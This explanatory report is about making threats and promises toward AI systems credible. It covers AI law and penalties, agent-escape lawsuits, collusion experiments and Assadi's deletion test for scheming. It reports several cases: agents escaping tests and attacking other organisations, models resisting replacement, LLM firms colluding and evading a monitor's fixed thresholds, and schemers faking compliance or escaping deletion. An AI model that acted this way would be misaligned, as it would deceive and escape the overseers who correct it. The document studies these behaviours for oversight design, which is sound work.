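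Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord of September 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes it as a list of steps that the companies said they would take voluntarily. One step is to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The companies choose the auditor, and the accord gives the auditor no power over them.

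### Audits and lawsuits under state law

A statute can make an audit compulsory, so the developer cannot end it. But the auditor only supplies evidence, so an audit requirement like the one in Illinois's SB 315 supports a punishment only if an official can act on a bad report and would want to.

The 2025 draft of California's AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and let people report their misconduct. A public register makes it easier to see who is auditing whom. It would work like the licences in the 1989 tax model only if enrolment were also valuable and the agency could strike off an auditor that colluded with a client.

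California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can also seek to punish a developer without relying on an auditor. ITPro reports that the state sued OpenAI in November. Bonta said that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". Unlike OpenAI, his office loses no revenue if OpenAI has to restrict its models, so its threat to sue is credible, although a judge will decide whether any penalty follows. Evaluators' reports could become evidence in such cases. That would give their findings consequences that evaluators cannot impose themselves, but it would also give developers a stronger reason to limit what evaluators see.

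## Working within legal limits on punishment

A judge who finds against OpenAI can order only what California law permits. Most enforcers face similar limits. A statute may cap the penalty, forbid a response, require a warning first or oblige the enforcer to act. Agents can read the statutes, so these limits change what punishment they expect before any breach.

### Running the test again

An analyst can find the effect of a legal limit by removing the responses it forbids, adding any it requires, correcting the gains and losses, and repeating the test. In the running example, a developer detects nine in ten breaches by an AI system that gains 4 from each. Withdrawing permissions takes 5 from the system and leaves the developer 1 better off, while suspension takes 10 and leaves the developer 3 worse off.

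| Legal limit | Developer's best response | System's expected loss | Does the system comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Withdraw permissions | 4.5 | Yes |
| *L* may not exceed 7 | Withdraw permissions | 4.5 | Yes |
| *L* may not exceed 4.2 | Withdraw fewer permissions | 3.78 | No |
| No selective withdrawal | Let it pass | 0 | No |
| A warning must come first | Warn | 0.9 | No |
| A warning alone is not enough | Withdraw permissions | 4.5 | Yes |

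With a cap of 4.2, the developer has to scale back its withdrawal of permissions. The detection rate would then have to exceed 4/4.2, or about 95 per cent, to deter the system. With a cap of 4 or less, no detection rate would deter it. A cap of 7 changes nothing, because it rules out only suspension, which the developer would not have carried out anyway.

In this test a cap cannot increase what a guilty agent expects to lose, since it removes only the harsher responses. One reason to accept weaker deterrence is that enforcers make mistakes. Suppose a compliant company earns 25 million euros a year in a country whose regulator wrongly fines one in twenty compliant companies each year. If the fine were above 500 million euros, the company would do better to leave.

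A legislator who bans selective withdrawal because it seems too lenient may end up with no punishment at all, since the developer would not carry out a suspension.

The effect of a required warning depends on how much the developer gains from issuing it. If the law provides a standard form, so that warning takes almost no effort, the developer gains 2 by warning and only 1 by withdrawing permissions. If the developer may warn repeatedly, it will do so after every breach and never withdraw permissions. If the law allows only one warning per system, the system can breach once and receive only a warning, and then it complies. A thousand copies of the system, each with its own record, could commit a thousand breaches and receive only warnings, so a warning to one copy should count as a warning to all of them.

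Regulators face similar rules. Under *N.Y. Gen. Bus. Law § 1103*, a social media company that has violated New York's reporting rules has 30 days after being notified to correct the violation. If the company owes nothing once it does, it can wait for the notice before complying and keep whatever it gained in the meantime.

The last row of the table shows a duty to act, which restores deterrence by forbidding the developer from issuing only a warning after a serious breach. The wording matters because a developer required only to "respond" can satisfy the duty with a warning.

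A limit can therefore weaken or strengthen a threat, depending on which option it removes. Even a ban on selective withdrawal, the milder punishment, can help if the developer has promised to suspend the system after a breach. As found earlier, the developer will keep that promise only if it would lose more than 4 by breaking it, or more than 3 if selective withdrawal is unavailable. If the loss is 3.5 and the developer detects only 75 per cent of breaches, the ban makes suspension credible and deters a system that would otherwise have breached.

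### Who enforces a duty to act

A duty to act is itself a threat against the overseer, which in the example is the developer. The developer would still prefer warning to withdrawing permissions by a margin of 1, so a regulator must be able and willing to make it lose more than 1 for stopping at a warning. The expected loss would have to exceed 5 to make the developer suspend.

California imposes a duty of this kind on companies that license their generative AI systems to others. The statute, which the law firm Orrick reproduces in *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment*, requires a provider to revoke a licence within 96 hours of discovering that the licensee has modified the system so that it can no longer label its output as the law requires. The provider is then both the state's agent and the licensee's overseer.

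Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4* sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation and counts each day as a separate violation. A provider that expects to pay this every day will revoke a licence that earns it less than about $1.8 million a year, but may prefer to keep a more valuable one and pay. If the state pursues only half of such cases, the threshold falls to about $0.9 million. The time limit for revoking starts only when the provider discovers the change, so the duty also gives the provider a reason not to look for changes.

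### Why courts refuse large penalties in contracts

Courts in common-law countries also limit the punishments that parties can write into a contract. When someone breaks a contract, the courts award compensation for the loss. They will usually enforce a sum that the parties fixed in advance as a reasonable estimate of that loss, but not a sum that is out of proportion to it. The usual justification is that contract law exists to compensate people and leaves punishment to the state. Judges also worry that a strong party could ruin a weak one over a trivial breach. Many economists object that well-advised companies should be free to agree to penalties as large as they like.

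American courts generally ask whether the sum a contract sets for a breach was reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court adopted a more lenient test, under which a sum is an unenforceable penalty only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having the contract performed. Schelling's example of a prison sentence for overtime parking would presumably fail this test, but the court upheld a charge of £85 on a driver who had overstayed two hours' free parking by almost an hour. The overstay had caused the operator no direct loss, but the charge kept spaces free for other drivers.

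This doctrine makes deterrence harder because a contractual penalty often has to make up for breaches that nobody discovers. Suppose a government department orders an AI system, and the developer can save $1 million by skipping a safety test. If the department discovers one omission in five, the penalty must exceed $5 million to make skipping the test unprofitable. But if each omission causes a loss of $1.5 million, a court may refuse to enforce more than that. The department would then have to discover more than two omissions in three.

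Some mechanisms would work with smaller fines than their designers chose. In the three-stage game between a buyer and a seller, a lie cost the seller 4 and the buyer's fine was 9. We could cut the buyer's fine to 4 and drop the seller's altogether. A buyer who lied and accepted the offer at 12 would still lose 2, so honesty would remain the only subgame-perfect outcome. The margin for error would be smaller, because the third party would have to collect the buyer's fine more than half the time, up from two times in nine. On the other hand, retaliation would cost the buyer 0.125 for each unit the seller loses, up from about 0.07.

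Legal limits constrain the scheme that scores a system on its prediction about its peer much more tightly. When the two types put the chance of an aligned peer at 80 and 40 per cent, a lie worth 4 required *K* to exceed 25, so the largest fine on a liar was about 16. If the two beliefs were 60 and 50 per cent, *K* would have to exceed 400, and the fine could reach 144. Few courts would let a regulator collect a fine that large under a contract with a developer. A developer scoring its own AI systems is only subtracting points, so it doesn't need a court.

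These fines follow from a report and a challenge, not from a breach of contract. In England, a drafter could argue with some force that they are therefore not penalties, because the penalty rule there covers only payments triggered by a breach. That argument is riskier in Australia, where the High Court decided in 2012 that the rule can apply without a breach. A designer therefore needs to decide which country's law will govern the contract before choosing the size of the fines.

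### Fines under the EU AI Act

The contract doctrine does not apply to a regulator's statutory fines, but these have other limits. The European Commission's *Article 101* page reproduces the rule for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. The Commission may fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, but only if the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently.

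For a developer with an annual turnover of 20 billion euros, the ceiling on the fine is 600 million. If the chance of a fine is 50 per cent, the expected loss is at most 300 million, so the fine alone doesn't deter a breach worth more than that. The alternative ceiling of 15 million applies below a turnover of 500 million. It can be severe for a small company, since it is 30 per cent of annual turnover for one that turns over 50 million.

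These are upper bounds. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, keep the fine proportionate, and take account of the provider's commitments under codes of practice. If it sets the fine at half the ceiling, the 300 million falls to 150 million. The Commission must also send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response. The hearing takes time and staff, but unlike a required warning, it doesn't give the Commission the option of stopping at a milder response.

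Delay reduces the threat further. A fine of 600 million in five years is worth about 370 million today to a company that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year. But if the ceiling depends on turnover in the year before the decision, it may rise by more than 10 per cent a year for a fast-growing developer. The Commission generally has five years to impose a fine, but a draft procedure would restart the period after any of six investigative steps, up to ten years in total, as Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*. That would make it harder for a developer to escape a fine by answering slowly.

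Concealment carries the same maximum fine as the breach itself. A provider can incur this fine by ignoring a formal request for documents, giving misleading information or refusing the Commission access to a model. This is sensible, because if the fine for withholding evidence were much smaller, a provider with something serious to hide would withhold the evidence and pay the fine.

Besides imposing fines, the Commission has been able to evaluate models and restrict their access to the market since 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026). Losing the European market could hurt a developer far more than a fine. But a restriction would deprive European companies of a product they use, so the threat of one is less credible for a moderate breach. A fine harms the public much less, which makes it a useful middle option.

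### What the Commission had done by December 2026

The Commission began with requests for information and sent the first formal ones on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security and outside evaluation. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate a model itself.

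In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their systems had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said that it had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had therefore imposed no fine yet, and its willingness to fine a leading developer remained untested.

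It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, because some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* predicts that this broad reading will lead to legal disputes.

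Even if the courts accept that reading, it gives developers only a weak reason to run tests carefully. If one careless test in twenty led to an escape that affected Europe, and each such escape had a 50% chance of bringing the full fine of 600 million, the expected fine for a careless test would be 15 million. A developer that cared only about the fine would skip any precaution that cost more than that.

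The Commission also has political reasons to hesitate. Bloomberg notes that the investigations could increase tensions with the United States, whose president has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. This risk counts toward the Commission's *c* in the test and could easily outweigh the cost of the legal work.

### How far the courts may change a fine

Under Article 101, the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A developer that expects a reduction will discount the threat, as it would with any reviewer. The power to increase a fine has the opposite effect because, much like a fee for appealing, it discourages appeals by guilty developers, who risk a larger fine.

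No court has reviewed a fine under this article, so the closest evidence comes from competition law, where the EU courts have similar powers over the Commission's fines. The outcomes of four well-known cases against technology companies varied widely. In 2022 the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, cancelled fines of 1.06 billion euros on Intel and 997 million on Qualcomm, and reduced Google's fine of 4.34 billion over the Android operating system by about 5 per cent. Both EU courts upheld Google's fine of 2.42 billion over its shopping service.

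Those rulings left about three quarters of the total fines in place. If that were typical, the expected loss of 300 million would fall to about 225 million. But we can't estimate how often courts cut fines from four famous cases, and the average is misleading because the courts upheld either nearly all of each fine or almost none of it. The Commission can also impose a new fine after losing, as it did in 2023 when it fined Intel 376 million for part of the same conduct. That was 14 years after the original fine, so a developer's managers could reasonably expect to have left before a similar dispute ended.

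### California and New York

The American penalties are much smaller. California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, report serious incidents and avoid certain false statements. A developer owes up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General may sue for the penalty, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

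New York's RAISE Act penalises the same four failures. New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) sets the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Three violations could cost $7 million in New York and $3 million in California. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York's legislature originally set maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million, but reduced them in an amendment that brought the law closer to California's, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The original provision, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026), also mentioned injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop something. As amended, the law mentions only monetary penalties in Section 1427. A developer with billions in revenue would probably have feared an injunction more than the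 higher penalties.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine for one breach, at a turnover of 20 billion | €600 million | $1 million | $1 million, or $3 million if repeated |
| Largest gain deterred at an even chance of the maximum | €300 million | $500,000 | $500,000, or $1.5 million if repeated |
| Who starts the case | The Commission | The Attorney General | The Attorney General |

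The comparison depends on how a court counts violations. Under the labelling law's daily rule, a company's penalties reach $1 million after 200 days. SB 53's penalty section has no such rule, so if a developer ignores its own framework for a year, a court might find one violation or many.

A low cap on penalties can also weaken the follow-through condition. A case against a large developer could take a team of state lawyers years, and a $1 million penalty might not cover the expense. An attorney general may still sue to deter future violations or gain publicity, but the penalty itself provides little reason to sue.

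### California's case against OpenAI

That may be one reason why California's suit against OpenAI seems, from its title page, to rely on older laws. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) reports that the California Attorney General's Office served a subpoena in late September, a month after announcing a formal investigation. In November the office filed its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, whose title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a section of its Civil Code on public nuisance, but not SB 53.

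California wants $2,500 for each violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the violations were the 80 or so occasions on which OpenAI allegedly admitted losing control of its agents, the total would be about $400,000. But the state also alleges that OpenAI misled its users about safety. If a court treated each of a million misled users as a separate violation, the total would be $5 billion. The amount per violation is therefore a poor guide to the size of the threat, which also depends on how a court counts violations.

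The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Taking back the profit can't deter a breach by itself unless detection is certain, because a developer that gains *g* and loses it with probability *p* is still ahead by (1 − *p*)*g* on average. But taking back the profit reduces the fine needed for deterrence. If the chance of punishment is 50%, the fine has to exceed the gain when the profit is also taken back, rather than twice the gain when it isn't.

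An injunction could matter most. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices. An order that slowed testing could cost far more than the penalties, and no per-violation cap would limit that cost.

OpenAI said that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it would keep working with the Attorney General's office (*CBS News*, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court had ruled on the claims when they were reported. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If that is true, OpenAI may have judged that disclosure would be more damaging than a dispute over the subpoenas. The EU's equal maximum penalty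 for concealment is meant to change that calculation.

### What stops a developer from deleting or suspending a model

The limits on how a developer can punish its own AI system come from several sources, and few exist for the system's benefit. One exception is a promise Anthropic made in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) to keep the weights, or numerical parameters, of every model it has released publicly. The promise also covers models that Anthropic uses significantly inside the company from then on, and it lasts at least as long as the company does.

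This rules out deleting those models but not suspending them or even permanently retiring them from service. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, but the model's weights should still exist. The company also interviews models about their preferences before retiring them, though it does not promise to act on those preferences.

Promising not to delete a system could make it easier to deter, even though the promise gives up the harshest punishment. One of Anthropic's reasons for giving it up was that some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. A system that wants to avoid deletion gains something by resisting or escaping, and the promise reduces that gain. Suppose the system's gain, *g*, is 4, and 1.5 of that comes from avoiding deletion. If it believes the promise, *g* falls to 2.5, and withdrawing permissions deters it at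 any detection rate above 50 per cent instead of 80. These numbers are only an illustration, and nobody has shown that the promise has this effect on real systems.

The promise is self-imposed, so Anthropic can change it, as it changed its pledge to pause. It could also conflict with the company's other rules. When Anthropic made the promise, its Responsible Scaling Policy allowed for deleting a model's parameters if the company could not secure them.

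A legal duty to keep evidence is harder to escape. Once a company expects a lawsuit, American courts generally require it to preserve relevant material and can penalise it for destroying that material. In 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*. The models that attacked Hugging Face are presumably evidence in California's suit. OpenAI could suspend them, or retrain a copy and store the original, but deleting them would be risky. A developer that deleted a model the European Commission wanted to evaluate might also face a fine for refusing access. The threat of deletion is therefore least credible after a serious public incident, when the developer most needs to keep the model for investigators.

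Contracts with customers make suspension expensive without forbidding it. A developer that has promised 99.9 per cent availability can have its service offline for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. A month's suspension would break that promise unless the contract made an exception for safety or a stand-by model took over. Withdrawing permissions is a milder punishment, but it leaves the developer only 1 better off. If customers could claim more than 1 for the missing functions, the developer would leave the AI system's breach unpunished. The contract doctrine on penalties helps by stopping customers from enforcing compensation far out of proportion to their loss.

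| Limit | Who can lift it | Can the developer delete the model? | Can it suspend the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to keep weights | Anthropic | No | Yes |
| Duty to preserve evidence | A court, or the end of the case | Not if the model is relevant | Yes, if it keeps a copy |
| Availability promised to customers | The customers | Yes, but it may owe compensation | Yes, but it may owe compensation |

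A developer can remove most of the contractual obstacle in advance by reserving the right in its customer contracts to restrict a system that breaks the developer's rules. It should also tell the safety team what the sales team has promised, because a threat to suspend the system is much less credible if the developer would then owe compensation to every major customer.

SB 53 can turn a self-imposed rule into a legal one. If a developer's published framework says it will suspend a system after a serious breach, failing to do so could cost the developer up to $1 million. In the running example, that penalty would change the developer's decision only if suspending the system would otherwise cost it less than $1 million. The law also doesn't require the framework to mention suspension.

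## Testing whether AI systems respond and auditors keep auditing

A developer that writes a suspension rule into its published framework still has to find out whether its AI systems respond to the rule and whether inspectors will keep looking once breaches become rare. Experiments on AI systems can help answer the first question. The second depends mostly on what inspectors gain from inspecting, and it matters just as much when a regulator oversees a developer.

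### A ban and a fine in the same market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared a written ban on collusion with enforced sanctions. They had language models run two firms that sold the same two products. In each round, both firms chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. Such firms can collude by dividing the market, each leaving one product to the other. Earlier research had found that language models come to divide markets this way even when they aren't told to collude and can't communicate with each other.

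The experiment had three conditions with 90 runs each, spread over six pairings of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. In one condition, the firms simply maximised profit. In another, each firm's prompt also contained a text forbidding collusion. In the third, a program monitored the firms for signs of collusion and penalised offenders with a warning, then fines, then suspension from the market. The fines took 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a firm's profit for the round. The program also sent the firms a notice every round with their current status and advice on how to recover from a penalty.

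| Condition | Average collusion (0 to 4) | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Enforced sanctions | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The ban had almost no effect. Pairs of GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with the ban than without it, but with 15 runs in each condition, the difference may be chance. Enforced sanctions reduced collusion in all six pairings, which is good evidence that these systems respond to penalties they experience.

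It is weaker evidence about threats, because the punishments were actually carried out. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and firms received at least one sanction in 81 of the 90 runs. On average, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round. The firms kept notes from round to round, so they may have learned from being fined instead of being deterred by the prospect of a fine. Comparing their behaviour before the first sanction with that of firms under no rule would help to separate these explanations. If they already colluded less in those rounds, the description of the sanctions must have had some effect by itself.

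The experiment also did not test the follow-through condition. The program applied its published rules, so nobody had to decide after a breach whether to punish. A fourth experimental condition could test credibility by sending the firms the same notices but never collecting the fines. If collusion started low and rose as fines went uncollected, that would suggest that the firms had believed the threat and then learned that it would not be enforced.

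Some of the difference between sanctions and the ban may also come from feedback, since firms under sanctions received it every round while firms under the ban saw only a fixed text. The program looked for the same market patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion, so a firm could have learned to avoid those patterns without competing much harder. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage this. The firms' total profit was 16 per cent lower with sanctions than with no rule, which suggests some real competition, but the fines may account for part of the drop.

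### Penalties that exist only in a prompt

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested AI models with penalties that would never be collected. Their benchmark contains 1,535 short scenarios, each a two-player game in which each player has two choices. In one, rival defence ministers decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or race to deploy them. Across 15 models, the two players reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61 per cent of cases.

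The researchers then added a few sentences to the scenarios for six of the models. There were five kinds of addition:

- a message in which the other party states what it intends to do;
- a contract that binds the other party to an action;
- a mediator's recommendation;
- a contract that penalises either party for failing to take a specified action;
- an offer of payment for taking that action.

The basic penalty text warned of "substantial monetary penalties and potential legal consequences". Another version emphasised credibility by naming a reputable institution that enforced such agreements consistently and fairly.

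All five additions improved results on average, by between 3 and 31 percentage points from a baseline of 62 per cent. The mediator had the largest effect, although it only recommended an action and threatened no penalty. The effect of the penalties is hard to interpret because the penalty text also specified which action to take, and the mediator's result suggests that models will often follow a recommendation without a penalty.

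The clearest sign that the models reasoned about commitment came from *Chicken*, a game in which adding commitment made outcomes worse. Two drivers head towards each other. Each would most like to go straight while the other swerves, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. When the models were told that the other driver had signed a contract to swerve, they often went straight, which is the best reply if the claim is true. Because both players were told this, crashes rose from 6 to 38 per cent. A non-binding message about the other driver's intentions raised them to only 26 per cent. The models may therefore have given more weight to a commitment than to a non-binding message, although the two texts also differed in other ways.

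To test whether its system responds to threats, a developer should state the gain from a breach, the penalty and the chance of punishment as numbers in the prompt. Suppose a breach gains the system 4 and the penalty takes away 10. A system that weighs the gain against the expected penalty should comply when the chance of punishment is above 40 per cent. The developer can vary the stated chance from 10 to 90 per cent and see whether behaviour changes near 40. A system that reacts only to the threatening tone would comply about as often at 10 per cent as at 90.

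To test the follow-through condition, the developer can tell the system what the developer would gain or lose by punishing a breach, instead of stating the probability of punishment. In one version, punishing would leave the developer 1 unit better off, and in the other, 3 units worse off. A system that reasons backwards from the end of the game should comply in the first version and breach in the second. If it complies equally in both, it may be believing threats without considering whether the developer would carry them out. That helps the developer only until the system gets better at reasoning backwards.

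### What prompts cannot show about trained-in goals

Small changes in presentation can reverse a model's behaviour. Cobben and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Opus play against itself in scenarios built like the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation occurred in 98 per cent of cases when they presented the scenarios as stories, but almost disappeared when they showed the model only a table of payoffs. A developer cannot infer from either result which goals, if any, the model would carry from one situation to another.

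A model that complies when a prompt includes a penalty has shown that it can use that information, but it may be working out what a sensible minister or company would do in the story. The money at stake is not the model's own. The prompt also supplies both the goal and the threat to it, whereas a threat to a deployed system has to obstruct a goal the system already has.

A model's failure to respond to a threat is also hard to interpret. The threat may not have been credible to the model, the penalty may have been too small, or the model may have had nothing at stake. Developers can narrow down the explanation by giving a system a real task and a real consequence for a breach, such as ending the session. Comparing the effect of that threat with that of a threat to delete the system next month would also test DeBardeleben's view that present systems lack durable preferences about their own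 future.

Tests with empty threats may also do lasting harm. Researchers publish their prompts, and later models that train on these publications can learn that people who threaten AI systems are often bluffing.

### Threatening a model with deletion

In *Testing for Scheming with Model Deletion*, Guive Assadi proposes a test for *scheming* in which the threat would be real. A model schemes if it understands how training changes its parameters and manipulates that process so that it can later gain power for goals its developers did not intend. Schemers are hard to find because a schemer that suspects it is under observation has good reason to behave well, since good behaviour gets it deployed and it can seek power later.

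In the test, a developer trains a model in a secure data centre and tells it that its parameters will soon be permanently deleted. If the model is a schemer with long-term goals of its own, it can no longer wait for a later chance to pursue them, so it has a reason to try to escape. It could also bargain by admitting that it is a schemer and letting the developer study it in return for a later reward. A model without such goals has much less reason to do either.

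Assadi puts the chance that the next large increase in model size produces schemers at 10 per cent. A schemer would attempt to escape with probability 0.55 and an honest model with probability 0.05. After an escape attempt, the probability that the model is a schemer is therefore

(0.1 × 0.55) / (0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.55.

Acceptance would be less informative. Assadi expects 30 per cent of schemers and 90 per cent of honest models to accept deletion, so acceptance would lower the probability of scheming from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent.

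The threat has to be real because a schemer that thinks it is a bluff can accept "deletion" to win the developer's trust. Suppose schemers who disbelieve the threat behave like honest models. If only half of schemers believed it, an escape attempt would raise the probability of scheming to 40 per cent, compared with 55 per cent if they all did. If none believed it, the test could not distinguish schemers from honest models.

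Assadi suggests making the threat believable with a contract under which the experimenters would owe a third party a ruinous sum, say $10 billion, if they failed to delete a model that accepted deletion. They would show the model the contract, along with press coverage to prove it was genuine.

This contract is a weak commitment. A model that calmly accepts deletion gives its developer some evidence that it is safe, so the developer will want to keep and sell it. The follow-through condition is therefore hardest to meet in the one case where the contract applies. The developer could also pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the contract, as in Schelling's story about the house buyer. Assadi thinks a model capable of conquering the world could probably tell whether a contract was binding, but such a model could also work out that the parties might cancel it. The third party would have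 to be one that refused to cancel, perhaps because it cared about the result of the test.

A developer that has promised to preserve the models it releases, as Anthropic has, would also have to run the test before release.

### Objections to the deletion test

A schemer might accept deletion even if it believes the threat. If it expects later models to share its goals, it can help them by making models of its kind look safe. Assadi thinks the strength of this objection depends on what the schemer wants. The sacrifice is less attractive if its goals require its own survival, if it prefers early results to late ones, or if it would rather bargain for a small but safe reward. Perhaps the most important factor is whether similar training reliably produces similar goals. If goals vary a lot between training runs, a schemer has little reason to accept deletion to help later models.

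A more exotic objection involves *acausal trade*, in which parties that cannot affect each other cooperate because each can predict the other's behavior. A schemer might accept deletion in the hope that future AI systems would reward it for having helped them. Assadi answers that future humans might equally want to reward a model that had confessed, so it is unclear whether acausal trade favors accepting deletion or confessing. Less capable schemers that could not reason this way might still resist deletion.

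The test could also give a false positive if an honest model imitated a rebellious AI from science fiction. Assadi suggests tracing an escape attempt to the training documents that influenced it most, and discounting the attempt if those documents are fiction or writing about AI risk. Reducing false positives is probably the most valuable way to improve the test. If honest models attempted to escape only 1 per cent of the time, an attempt would raise the probability of scheming to about 86 per cent. If instead every schemer attempted to escape, but honest models still did so 5 per cent of the time, an attempt would raise it to only 69 per cent.

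Since the developer loses the model, the test could double the cost of training. To reduce that cost, companies could share one test, or a developer could copy a half-trained model, alter the copy slightly at random, finish training both and threaten only one. A cheaper option is for the developer to alter the model's internals to make it more credulous and then bluff. The developer would then not have to commit to carrying out the threat, but the techniques for altering the model may not work. Assadi also finds it plausible that the models would deserve moral consideration, in which case threatening and deleting them could be wrong, though deploying a dangerous model would be wrong too.

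In the available trials, the threats of deletion were only bluffs. Someone told Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the test was under way, and it accepted deletion. In the second trial, OpenAI's o1-preview was a little less compliant but did not resist. Assadi thinks this trial is negligible evidence about whether the model was scheming, since nobody deleted it or tried to convince it that they would.

### Promising a reward instead

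In the deletion test, a schemer will confess only if it expects the developer to pay the promised reward. A promise needs credibility for the same reason as a threat, and the calculation is similar. Suppose a developer promises an AI system a reward worth *R* for every period in which it detects no breach, and the system thinks there is a chance *t* that the developer will keep its word. A breach gains the system 4 and forfeits the reward only if the developer detects it, which happens with probability *p*. The system complies if

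*p* × *t* × *R* > 4.

With *p* = 0.9 and *R* = 5, *t* has to be above 89 per cent. A threat to take away 5 would need to be equally believable.

A reward takes more resources than a threat that works, because the developer has to give the reward every time the system complies. But rewards also let the system check whether the developer keeps its promises. After giving a hundred rewards, the developer has a record it can show to later systems. A developer with little reputation may do better to start with small, frequent rewards than to promise one large reward much later. A false alarm will damage the record if it causes the developer to withhold a reward from a system that complied, because that system has reason to think the developer broke its promise.

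An AI system may also keep its side of a deal without weighing the reward, because it learned from human writing, in which people usually feel some obligation to keep deals they have made. A developer can test this by varying the stated chance of receiving the reward. If compliance rises steadily with that chance, the system is probably weighing the reward. If compliance jumps as soon as there is any deal, the system may be following a norm about keeping agreements, and a larger reward might add little.

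### Why a heavier penalty can reduce inspection

The chance of detection has so far been fixed, but detection depends on someone deciding to inspect. Suppose a developer finds a breach only if it inspects the AI system's work. Each inspection lowers the developer's payoff by 0.2. Catching a breach raises it by 1, the developer's net benefit from withdrawing permissions in the running example. The system gains 4 from a breach and loses 5 if caught.

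Inspecting is worthwhile only if there are breaches to find, as for the strict regulator in Buscemi and colleagues' model. The only equilibrium is therefore *mixed*, meaning that each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

Let *a* be the chance of an inspection and *m* the chance of a breach. The system is indifferent when 5*a* = 4, so the developer inspects 80 per cent of the time. The developer is indifferent when 1 × *m* = 0.2, so the system breaches 20 per cent of the time.

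If the system's loss doubles to 10 and the developer's gain from imposing it stays the same, the system would stop breaching at the old inspection rate, but then the developer would stop inspecting. In the new equilibrium, the developer inspects only 40 per cent of the time and the system still breaches 20 per cent of the time. The larger penalty reduces how often the developer inspects but not how often the system breaches, which depends on the developer's own payoffs.

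| System's loss if caught | Developer's gain from a catch | Inspection rate | Breach rate | Breaches nobody finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 20% | 4% |
| 10 | 1 | 40% | 20% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| 10 | 2 | 40% | 10% | 6% |

Doubling the penalty triples the share of periods with an undetected breach (last column). The third row is worse, and the case it describes is probably common. Harsher punishments tend to burden the enforcer more, so the enforcer gains less from catching a breach and breaches become more frequent. The fourth row could describe a regulator that keeps the fines it collects from a developer. A heavier fine then gives the regulator a stronger reason to inspect, and breaches become rarer.

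This analysis assumes that the overseer decides each time whether to inspect. If it could commit to inspecting slightly more than 40 per cent of the time, a penalty of 10 would deter every breach, at a cost of about 0.08 per period. One way to get closer to such a commitment is to delegate audits to a manager whose pay depends on carrying them out, as in the tax model.

Another way to keep auditors inspecting is to make sure there are always breaches to find. A developer could plant fake breaches in a fifth of the cases and pay an auditor 1 for each breach it catches, real or fake. On average, these payments would cover the cost of inspecting even if the AI system never misbehaved. This works only if the auditor can't tell which breaches are fake. Someone other than the auditor must also plant the breaches and make the payments, because catching a fake breach prevents no harm.

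### What people do in inspection games

Experiments with people only partly support the theory. In a laboratory game that Heiko Rauhut reported in 2009, heavier punishment for stealing led inspectors to inspect less, as the equilibrium predicts, but participants also unexpectedly stole less. People may respond directly to the size of a penalty, or be slow to notice that inspections have become rarer.

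Daniele Nosenzo, Theo Offerman and colleagues later compared fines for people caught breaking a rule with bonuses for people whom an inspection found to be complying. In theory, bonuses reduce compliance when the inspector has to pay them, because they make inspecting a compliant person more expensive. In the developer's case, a bonus that cost it 0.1 would raise the breach rate from 20 to about 27 per cent. In the experiment, fines improved compliance, but bonuses had a much weaker effect than the theory predicts.

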